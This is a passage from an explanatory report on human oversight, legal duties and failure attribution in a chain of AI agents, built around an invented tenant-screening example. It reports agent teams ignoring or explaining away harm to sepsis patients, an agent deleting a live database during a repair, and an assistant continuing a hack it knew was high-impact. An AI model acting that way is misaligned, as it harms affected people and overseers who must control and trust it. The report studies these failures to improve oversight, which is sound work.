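| Separate identity check | 80 | 28 | 20 |

About three in four of the check's alarms identify real mix-ups. Only one in fifteen of the officer's reversals corrects one, the same as the share of wrong refusals in the pile. Adding a second officer who sees the same screen doesn't make the reversals more accurate.

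The identity check also makes better use of the officer's time. If L allows ten minutes for each refusal, it spends 250 hours a year on review. If the officer spent that time on only the 108 flagged files, each would get more than two hours. The officer could then telephone a former landlord instead of rereading a recommendation.

In this example, a 5% reversal rate does not prove that anybody is really checking, though managers may be tempted to treat it as proof. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* acknowledges that its own detailed scheme for recording decisions cannot distinguish a substantive override from a ceremonial one. L could test whether the officer is checking by planting mix-ups in the officer's queue, using invented applicants. An officer who overturns 5% of decisions at random would rarely catch more than three out of twenty planted mix-ups, whereas one who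 carries out the identity check should catch about sixteen.

B is the obvious choice to run the check, because it holds both the record and the applicant's details. If B won't do it, L can ask the applicant, who is independent of every agent in the chain. Before refusing anyone, L could write to say that it had found unpaid rent in a certain town and year, and ask whether this was correct. If all 100 wrongly matched applicants and one in five of the others objected, L would have 380 files to recheck. At €40 each, that would cost €15,200, compared with €60,000 for rechecking every refusal. L would still need B to pass on the reason for each result, and L's letter should leave out details that might identify the stranger.

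### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has two articles on human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 applies to providers, such as A and B. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires them to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

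The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as L, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

These duties match the four conditions unevenly:

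| Condition | What the articles provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Whether they see the evidence in a particular case |
| Time and skill | Competence, training and support | How many cases one person may handle |
| Power | Authority to override or stop the system | Whether using it harms the person's career |
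| Independent evidence | A separate check by two people, for remote biometric identification only | Every other kind of system |

The gap in the first row matters most for L. An officer who knows that one refusal in fifteen is a mix-up understands the system's limits very well, but still cannot tell which refusals are mix-ups.

The rule on biometric identification comes closest to what L needs. When a system identifies someone by their face, for example, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can relax this for the police and border authorities. C's agent makes the same kind of mistake when it attaches a record to the wrong person, but the rule does not cover matches based on names.

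Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by certain EU product-safety laws, such as AI in medical devices. These dates cover the duties of deployers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* also shows, and the written agreements with suppliers that Article 25 requires.

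Some systems will stay exempt for longer. A provider that has put a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This favours products that stay the same, since a provider that replaces the model inside its agent every few months would have to consider each time whether the change was significant.

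Providers also lack an official standard for effective oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that's enough.

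### When a supplier's score is the decision

EU data protection law is already in force and goes further in one respect, by restricting certain automated decisions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The article applies when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A company might hope to avoid the article by having an employee sign off on the decision at the end.

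The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this much harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores.

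Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that companies could get around Article 22, leaving a gap in protection, if the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision. The customer could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally doesn't have one, while SCHUFA, which does, would have no duty to give it. The refused applicant has the same problem with L and B.

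In the tenant chain, B's result could therefore count as a decision even though an officer at L signs the refusal. If A's assistant recommends refusal whenever B's result is poor, and the officer overturns only 5% of those recommendations, the result still decides 95% of these cases. The court named no percentage, but 95% is probably close enough to "almost all". Just as L can't see inside B, B can't see how often L's officer overturns recommendations, so it may not know whether its result counts as a decision.

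If B's result is a decision, B needs a legal basis for making it automatically. The regulation allows this when it is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. B has no contract with applicants. Consent is doubtful too, since somebody who needs a home can hardly refuse. If B did rely on consent, it would have to let applicants contest the result with a person at B. That would be an improvement, because B's staff can see the record.

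B has these duties only if, like SCHUFA, it decides for itself how to judge people. If it followed its client's instructions, the duties would fall on the client. The ruling applies less clearly to C, which returns a record rather than an assessment, though C must still keep personal data accurate. Awkwardly, the ruling also means that the more thoroughly L's officer reviews each case, the less B's result counts as a decision and the weaker the applicant's claim to an explanation from B becomes.

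### What a supplier must explain despite its trade secrets

In 2025 the CJEU considered what that explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so she had good reason to ask why she had been refused.

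Under the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, and neither would a description of every step in the calculation. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

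The credit scoring agency doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. But if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. A supplier therefore can't avoid review just by claiming secrecy.

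This suits the tenant chain well. If B told the applicant that they would have passed without the unpaid rent from 2022, the applicant would know that the record belonged to someone else. B would not have to reveal how it weighs rent against income. If C objected that the full record contains a stranger's personal data, an authority could compare the two people in private.

Getting an explanation through the courts is slow. The Viennese court referred CK's case in February 2022 and received its answer three years later. An applicant would have had to find somewhere else to live long before then. An explanation is much more useful if it arrives before L sends the refusal, and L can require this by contract without waiting for a court.

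### How often people catch a machine's mistake

Even if L gave its officer the record and the applicant's past addresses, the officer might miss the mismatch because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The AI Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this tendency.

Experiments with doctors suggest that awareness is not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to under 50%.

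Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had each received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The errors lowered scores despite the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

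Not every study finds the effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. But people may have trusted both too much, which a comparison between the two would not reveal. An officer who would defer to a senior colleague may defer to A's assistant in the same way.

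The radiologists could have used the image to overrule the suggestion, but L's officer has no equivalent evidence. Automation bias therefore becomes a problem for L only once the officer has evidence to check, and L should then design the task to reduce that bias. For example, the officer could compare the two sets of addresses and record whether they match before seeing the assistant's recommendation.

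Figures on agents' requests for permission suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the actions for which it asked permission. That rate could reflect carelessness, but if 98% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved even more. Interpreting the rate would require knowing how many of the approved actions were mistakes.

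Another Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent while it was working in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This can work for a programmer who sees the code change on the screen, but not for L's officer, who has nothing to watch.

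### When every agent checks only its own part

L might hope that the agents will check one another, easing some of the officer's burden. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well teams of agents do this. It compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same tasks. The team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The comparison covered five of Anthropic's models, usually with about thirty runs of each arrangement.

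In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

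Teams sacrificed patient safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the others dropped by 12 to 17, so more capable models did not always do worse.

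Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Three facts about each run (whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it) accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams.

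That percentage may be too high. The researchers used another AI model to establish those three facts from the transcripts, and they told it beforehand how badly each program had performed. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but knowing the result could still have influenced what it looked for. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

The results of the attempted remedies are more useful to L. Peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, and a group chat helped only some of the models. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent became the safety lead, with responsibility for the final result and permission to change any file. A similar arrangement worked best in a third set of tasks, in which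 teams wrote consulting proposals.

The experiment had no human reviewers or separate companies, and all the agents could see a shared workspace. A chain of opaque agents is probably harder to fix, because nobody has permission to change C's files. But the tenant chain has the same weakness. B checks that its agent judges records sensibly, C checks that its agent returns records quickly, and no one tests whether the right people get homes. L could have a named person test this by submitting test applications to the whole chain, with authority to suspend it if too many went wrong.

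### Whether the officer is a moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what can happen to people in the officer's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

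One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Much of the early blame fell on the control room operators, who made mistakes partly because their instruments were misleading. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

L's officer fits this description when a mix-up comes to light. The officer's name is on the refusal, the result looked normal, and nothing on the screen could have revealed the error. A and B can each point out that a person at L made the decision, much as Workday has told the court that it made none of the challenged decisions. If an applicant wins compensation, L will normally pay it, but the officer could lose a good reputation or a job.

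But the idea doesn't excuse everything an officer does. Suppose the officer signed without reading the recommendation, which showed a different middle name from the one on the form. Or suppose an applicant called to say the debt wasn't theirs, and the officer refused to look into it. In both cases it is fair to blame the officer, who had relevant evidence and the power to act on it.

In some real cases, both the human reviewer and the company are at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was the only person criminally charged. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, though federal investigators found that the company had supervised its drivers poorly, had switched off the car's own emergency braking during automated driving, and had not designed its system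 to alert the driver when emergency braking was necessary.

At L, more of the blame for mix-ups belongs to the manager who designed the review. The manager could have asked A for an identity check, or let applicants see the reason for a refusal before it became final. Once rechecks show that one refusal in fifteen is wrong, a manager who changes nothing is using the officer's signature as protection from blame. The officer then has a duty to report the problem, but can't be expected to solve it by checking the same screen more carefully.

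### Matching review to risk

L did not have the resources to investigate every step of every application, and trying to would probably make its staff less attentive. IMDA's group accepted that meaningful human review becomes harder to sustain as agents work faster and on more complicated tasks. It suggested a graduated system in which people monitor routine tasks and handle exceptions, but must authorise more significant decisions.

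Tomašev and colleagues offer criteria for deciding which tasks are which. Oversight should be stricter when failure has serious consequences (*criticality*), when nobody can undo the result (*reversibility*), and when it is difficult or expensive to check whether the agent did the task properly (*verifiability*). For L, this could mean the following:

| Step | If it goes wrong | Review |
|---|---|---|
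| Converting a document to another format | Easy to notice and repeat | Automatic checks |
| Accepting an applicant | L bears most of the loss | Recheck a random sample |
| Refusing because of low income | The applicant loses a home, but the payslips are in the file | Officer checks the payslips |
| Refusing because of an outside record | The applicant loses a home, and the file hides the mistake | Identity check, then the officer |

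The main danger is that an action gets the wrong label, so L should not let an agent classify its own actions. In IMDA's invented case, Alice's assistant correctly classed its hack as high-impact but carried on anyway. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database during a repair it treated as routine. It is safer to assign each type of action a level of review in advance and enforce it with ordinary code.

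Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to notice when a request is ambiguous and either question it or ask a person. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. In a long chain, they warn, each agent may pass on a request that breaks no rule but makes no sense in context. B's agent might question a request when a record matches a common surname and little else. But they observe that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so L would do better to insist on a fixed rule, such as sending a person every record that matches on fewer than three details.

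L also has to limit how much work each person reviews. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no general figure because the answer depends on the task. L's officer has plenty of time to review six refusals a day. If L grew tenfold without hiring anyone, the officer would have eight minutes for each refusal, even with no other work to do.

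### Tasks to keep away from agents

No amount of review is enough for a task where a mistake would be serious, hard to undo, and impossible for anyone to detect in time. A reviewer can sign off on such a task but can't make it safer. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks applies this reasoning very cautiously. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about cost, that monitoring an agent on a high-consequence task can be so expensive that delegating to a human is cheaper.

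If L gave up agents altogether, assessing all 10,000 applications by hand at €40 each would cost €400,000 a year, far more than the €60,000 it pays A. L could instead let the agents accept people and have its own staff decide every case the agents would have refused. That would cost another €60,000, the same as the thorough rechecks.

People make mistakes too. Clerks confused tenants with one another long before agents existed, and a letting officer may have prejudices that a records search does not. Moving a task back to a person makes the decision more accurate only if that person does the task better, which here means comparing more than a surname and a date of birth. But human review also matters for a reason other than accuracy. Someone who loses a home because of a decision should be able to speak to a person who knows the reason and can change the result. An officer who has assessed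 the case can be that person.

If B runs the identity check and passes on the reason for each result, L can reasonably keep delegating and have its officer examine the 108 doubtful files. If B will do neither, L should not refuse anyone based on B's result alone.

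## Keeping records that show which agent caused the harm

Even with an identity check, about twenty mix-ups a year would get past L. When an affected applicant complains, somebody has to work out which company made the mistake. The evidence will mostly be records the companies made months earlier, before anyone expected a dispute.

### What to record at each handover

Each application sent to C passes through three handovers: from L to A, from A to B and from B to C. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. An investigator also needs to know on whose authority the agent asked, and which version of the software answered. For the handover from B to C, the record could look like this:

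| Item | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked and who answered | B's agent and C's agent, with the company behind each | Whom to question |
| Authority | L's case number; permission to fetch one applicant's rental record | Whether B's agent was allowed to ask |
| What B sent | Full name, date of birth, past addresses | Whether C could have told two people apart |
| What C returned | The whole record, including the name and addresses on it | Whose record it was |
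| Version | The model, instructions and matching rule in use that day | Whether a later test examines the same software |

C's reply can settle the main question without C's help. If B keeps it with the applicant's form, anyone who compares the two can see that the record belongs to somebody else. The other items help explain why C sent the wrong record. For example, if B's agent sent only a surname and a date of birth, much of the fault may be B's.

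*Auditable Agents*, a paper from April 2026, proposes ways to measure how good such records are. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. *Record fidelity* is the share of necessary details recorded for the logged actions. A log containing only the time of each call to C would score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

The log should also include failed attempts. Suppose B's agent first sends C a full name and three past addresses, and C finds nothing. The agent then tries again with only the surname and date of birth, and C returns a stranger's record. A log of the second attempt alone would not show that B's agent had better details and dropped them. According to *Auditable Agents*, current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers as separate stages.

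One missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. L might require every record to match one of the applicant's past addresses. If nobody logged those addresses, an auditor cannot tell whether B followed the rule, however many other entries the log contains. *Auditable Agents* therefore also measures the share of an organisation's rules for which the log is enough to tell whether the rule was followed.

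### Who should hold the records

If L held the full records of every company, it would have strangers' personal data and could learn a good deal about how B and C work, so B and C would probably refuse. If each company kept only its own records, C could rewrite an embarrassing entry. A reasonable compromise is for both sides of a handover to keep a copy of the record and exchange a signed *hash*, a short code computed from the contents. Changing even one letter changes the code, so if C later altered its copy, it would no longer match the hash B holds.

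*Auditable Agents* describes four levels of protection against tampering. At level 0, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is tied to the one before it by a hash, so changing one breaks the chain. At level 3, the company also signs its entries, which lets an outsider check them without trusting the company's system. If the company signs an old log, the signature proves only that nobody has changed the log since then.

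This protection need not slow an agent down much. In one test, a tool that checked each action beforehand and kept a signed, chained log added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The researchers who ran the test also built the tool, and they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system.

Splitting the records makes it harder to follow the chain. When C's agent returned the wrong record, the full chain of responsibility ran from C back through B and A to L. C's log contains only two of the four links, C and its caller, B. B's log adds A, and A's log adds L. L's own log has no entry for the lookup. *Auditable Agents* calls the average number of links recovered the *attribution chain depth*, and the share of actions with a complete chain *attribution completeness*. For this lookup, C's log alone gives a depth of two and a completeness of zero.

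To join the logs, an investigator needs a right to see each company's copy and an identifier that appears in all of them, such as L's case number. L can ask for both in its contract with A and require A to pass the terms on. The paper lists as an open problem how several companies could reach a joint finding without any of them seeing the whole record.

### Carrying L's authority to C

A *delegated credential* is a digital token that shows whom an agent is acting for. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an August 2026 post from an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, includes a sample. The token lists the person who granted authority and, nested one inside another, the agents acting for that person. It also lists the task number, one permitted action, the resource that action may affect, and an expiry time.

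In the tenant chain, such a token could allow B's agent to fetch one rental record for one application, acting for an officer at L through A's assistant. C's agent would check the token before answering and store it with its reply. C would then know that the request originated with a letting company, which it would not learn from A2A alone.

No company can buy this as a finished product yet. Since version 1.0 of A2A, an agent can pause a task and ask for authorisation, and the request can travel up the chain until it reaches a person. But the protocol does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can withdraw it. AGNTCY offers verifiable identities for agents and rules about which tools each one may use, but it does not issue tokens tied to a single task.

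The post also notes that an A2A request does not have to specify which of the remote agent's skills the client wants, so the remote agent works it out from the text. B and C could later disagree about what B had asked for. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow what the client was already allowed to do, so a dishonest agent could not use it to gain more power.

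B may also object to a token that tells C who B's customers are. A case number that only L can interpret would hide those customers from C and still let L find the right entry later, but C could not use it to check whether the request was authorised.

Standards bodies have begun work on both identity and logging. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, with identity and authentication among its main research priorities. Its concept paper discusses how existing identity standards could be adapted for systems with several agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decisions.

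Srinivasan, who reviewed this work in June 2026, concluded that what was missing was a legal duty to use it. A concept paper sets no requirements for companies. The OpenTelemetry conventions are more immediately useful, because an investigator can combine two companies' logs more easily if both use the same names for the same things. But the conventions don't require C to keep a log or show it to anyone.

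### Permission, action and cause

An investigator has to establish whether an agent was allowed to act, what it did, and whether its action caused the harm. A credential helps show what the agent was allowed to do, and a signed log helps show what it did. *Auditable Agents* observes that research on credentials has dealt with who may act, but that tracing which agent in a chain caused an outcome remains largely unsolved.

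In the PocketOS incident, the token permitted the deletion and nobody disputed that the agent had sent the command, but neither fact settled which of the four companies was responsible for the loss.

An agent can also break a rule without causing harm. B's agent would do so if it consulted a records company that L had not approved but got the right person's record. C's agent, by contrast, could harm the applicant while acting with full permission, by returning a stranger's record.

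### How well software can trace a failure

*Failure attribution* is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defined the problem for teams of AI agents and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of logs from 184 failed tasks. In each log, human experts marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best methods at the time found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing finds the step in about 4% of the logs from a hand-built system and 19% of the others, so the methods were barely useful for finding steps.

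Results improved considerably in 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traced how an error spreads from one step to the next and looked for agents stuck in unproductive loops. Its method found the step that caused the failure in 32.8% of the hand-built cases and 50.0% of the others, about 45% overall.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did better still. Its software first maps which steps used the output of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and uses a language model to judge which correction would have rescued the task. In one case, an agent fetched a table of film rankings, and a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the table with another list, so the final answer was five films instead of six. The software attributed the error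 to the second agent, as the experts had.

| Method and benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best methods of 2025 on Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues on Who&When | 69% | 45% |
| Deng and colleagues on Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues on Who&When Pro (text) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The two 2026 methods ran on different language models, so the gap between their results is not due to the methods alone. *RecordRoute* (2026) and *CoLFA* (2026) proposed further methods in November.

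The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers created the 12,326 failed runs in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, by inserting an error into successful runs. These planted errors seem easier to spot than natural ones. A language model given the whole log and asked to find the mistake picked the right step about 70% of the time on the Pro cases that Deng and colleagues used, but at most 18% of the time on Who&When.

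Naming the right agent can also hide a wrong explanation. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that software can name the right agent but the wrong step, because agents act many times in one task. For L, it may be enough to learn that the problem lies with C. But C could fairly object to paying for a mistake it did not make because it made another that nobody has identified.

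The benchmarks use different rules for assigning blame. In Who&When, blame goes to the agent that made the earliest decisive error, which in a mix-up is C. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *Seeing the Whole Elephant* collects 220 failures, instead blame a later agent if it had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. Under that rule, the same mix-up would count against B once B's contract requires an identity check. The experts in that study sometimes disagreed about which agent was at fault and at which step. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

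*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) offers a more useful description for a dispute between companies. Its software checks selected handovers to determine whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In an ordinary mix-up, C introduced the error, and B and A passed it on. Across five sets of failures, this method found the right step 2 to 11 percentage points more often than asking the same model about the whole log at once.

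### When another company's log is missing

All these methods assume that the investigator has one log covering every agent. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a less complete log. Given the full log, including each agent's inputs and settings, a language model identified the right agent in 62% of cases and the right step in 28%. Given only the agents' outputs, it identified the right agent in 51% and the right step in 16%. They also judged that at least 21% of the cases in Who&When could not be settled reliably from outputs alone.

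The tenant chain would probably be harder, because whole companies would be missing from the logs. If L and A pooled theirs, C would not appear. Software that has to choose from the recorded steps would identify A or B as the cause, and its answer would not show L that the real culprit was missing. Before using such a tool, L should check the logs against the map of the chain to make sure every party's log is included.

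*Auditable Agents* also describes a way to identify agents when their logs have disappeared. Each agent's model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the words it chooses, and an auditor with the right key can look for it. In groups of four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all the agents' names removed, it identified the right agent only 22–24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The companies have to install the pattern beforehand, and it would not help with C's reply, which is a database record rather than model-written text.

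### Does a share of the work measure fault?

Some researchers would rather calculate each agent's responsibility from the structure of the chain. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) gives each handover a *delegation degree* between 0 and 1, the fraction of decision-making authority that the sender passes on. An agent's *accountability weight* is the authority it received multiplied by the fraction it kept, which is 1 for the last agent in the chain.

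Suppose L passes 0.9 of its authority to A, A passes on 0.8 of what it has, and B passes on 0.5:

- A's weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18.
- B's weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.36.
- C's weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

These weights add up to 0.90, although Sun states that they always add up to 1. The error is in the proof, where the terms of the sum cancel to leave the first delegation degree, here 0.9, but Sun writes 1. The formula gives weights only to the agents that receive work, so it leaves out the 0.10 that L kept. Including L would make the weights add up to 1. Without L, the formula assigns all the responsibility only if L hands over all its authority.

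Sun also proves an upper limit on any one agent's weight, but with these figures the limit is 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. The April 2026 version of the paper contains no experiments, only plans for them.

A corrected sum would still not measure fault, because the weights do not depend on what anyone did. They would be the same whether C returned a stranger's record or A's assistant misread a correct one. They also reward carelessness, because B could escape responsibility by checking nothing. If B trusted C completely and passed on all its authority, B's weight would fall from 0.36 to zero and C's would rise to 0.72. The weights may be useful beforehand as a rough measure of how much control each party has kept, but an investigator should not use them to decide who pays.

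### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A better test is to ask whether the harm would have occurred if a particular party had acted properly. Lawyers call this the *but-for* test, and computer scientists call it a *counterfactual* test. Using the earlier estimates, the results for the year's hundred mix-ups look very different from the weights:

| Party | Weight | Proper conduct | Mix-ups prevented |
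|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.10, if included | Recheck every refusal | 80 |
| A | 0.18 | Report B's result accurately | 0, because it already did |
| B | 0.36 | Compare each record with the applicant's details | 90 |
| C | 0.36 | Return the right person's record | 100 |

The last column adds up to 270 because several companies could have prevented the same mix-up. The column shows which companies could have stopped the harm, but a contract or a legal rule has to settle how much each one pays. The numbers also depend on what each company should have done. If A should have required B to compare the records, A could have prevented ninety mix-ups too.

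The simple test sometimes clears every agent involved. Suppose B buys records from both C and a competitor, each wrongly reports a stranger's debt as the applicant's, and either debt is enough for a refusal. C and the competitor can each truthfully say that the applicant would have been refused anyway. The investigator then has to ask what would have happened if both had reported correctly.

Investigators can run the test by repeating the task with one thing changed. This is easy with C's matching rule, which always gives the same answer to the same request. B's agent may give different answers, so investigators need to run it several times. If it recommended refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the stranger's record, but in only 3 of 20 with the applicant's own, the stranger's record very probably caused the recommendation.

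Many attribution tools don't rerun the task to check whether a correction would have helped. Liao and colleagues, for example, ask a language model to judge this instead. Chen and colleagues did rerun tasks, which raised their best method's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Audita's shared record

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine the counterfactual test with protected records. Their system works in four stages:

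1. Every agent signs each message and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The messages go into a shared record that nobody can secretly change.
2. After a harm, the system discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome.
3. It looks for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm, and reruns the task to confirm the result.
4. It checks separately whether each party broke a duty that the organisation had registered in advance.

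Each cause gets a grade, which in the simplest cases is 1 divided by the number of things that have to change together to prevent the harm. When the two records companies make the same mistake, both records have to change, so each company gets 1/2. In an ordinary mix-up, correcting C's record alone would prevent the refusal, so C gets 1. If B had a duty to check the record, checking it would also have prevented the refusal, so B also gets 1. Unlike Sun's weights, these grades are not shares and need not add up to 1.

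The fourth stage prevents the system from blaming everyone who contributed. A party counts as culpable only if it broke a duty and helped cause the harm. A's assistant, which accurately passed on a normal-looking result, would be involved but not culpable.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of agents solving school mathematics problems, and measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. Asking a language model to name the culprit gave an average error of 0.589, while Audita's average error was 0.159 without access to the right answers. In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake and the agent that combined the answers were joint causes, so a method that names only one culprit would miss the other.

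The researchers also simulated 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita named nobody, but language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". This is a good reason not to treat a language model's confident answer as proof of fault.

Audita's scores warrant some caution because Du and Chen calculated the correct grades using the same theory of causation that the system applies. The system made no errors on its simulated robot accidents, which shows that it applies the theory correctly but not that a court would agree with the theory. The choice of duties matters even more. When the researchers changed only the registered duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases.

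The system also requires a lot from other companies. L, A, B and C would all have to send their messages through one recorded channel, keep their signing keys safe, and let an auditor rerun the exact software they used that day. C could probably do this for a matching rule. B might not be able to if its agent runs on another company's model that has since changed. Reruns would then give only a statistical estimate. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents outside the channel, the system could no longer trace part of the responsibility, but it did not shift that part onto anyone else.

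Without these conditions, the advantage disappears. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about the same as ordinary methods using the same model. Companies that want reliable answers after a failure should therefore improve the evidence they keep before buying better software to analyze it.

### Reasons, secrets and missing evidence

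Even a complete log may not show why an agent acted. B's agent might write that it recommended refusal because of unpaid rent, when the deciding factor was actually a low income. An investigator can test the explanation by removing the unpaid rent from the agent's input and running it again. If the agent still recommends refusal, the unpaid rent was probably not decisive. The written reasoning is worth keeping because it suggests explanations to test, but the messages and actions are stronger evidence.

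Detailed logs are also dangerous to keep. They would contain applicants' bank details, strangers' court records and perhaps the access tokens that agents use. A log that stores every message could accumulate secrets, as Cloudflare's support cases did before the Drift theft. Software should therefore remove passwords and tokens before it writes an entry, and each company should store only what might help decide a dispute.

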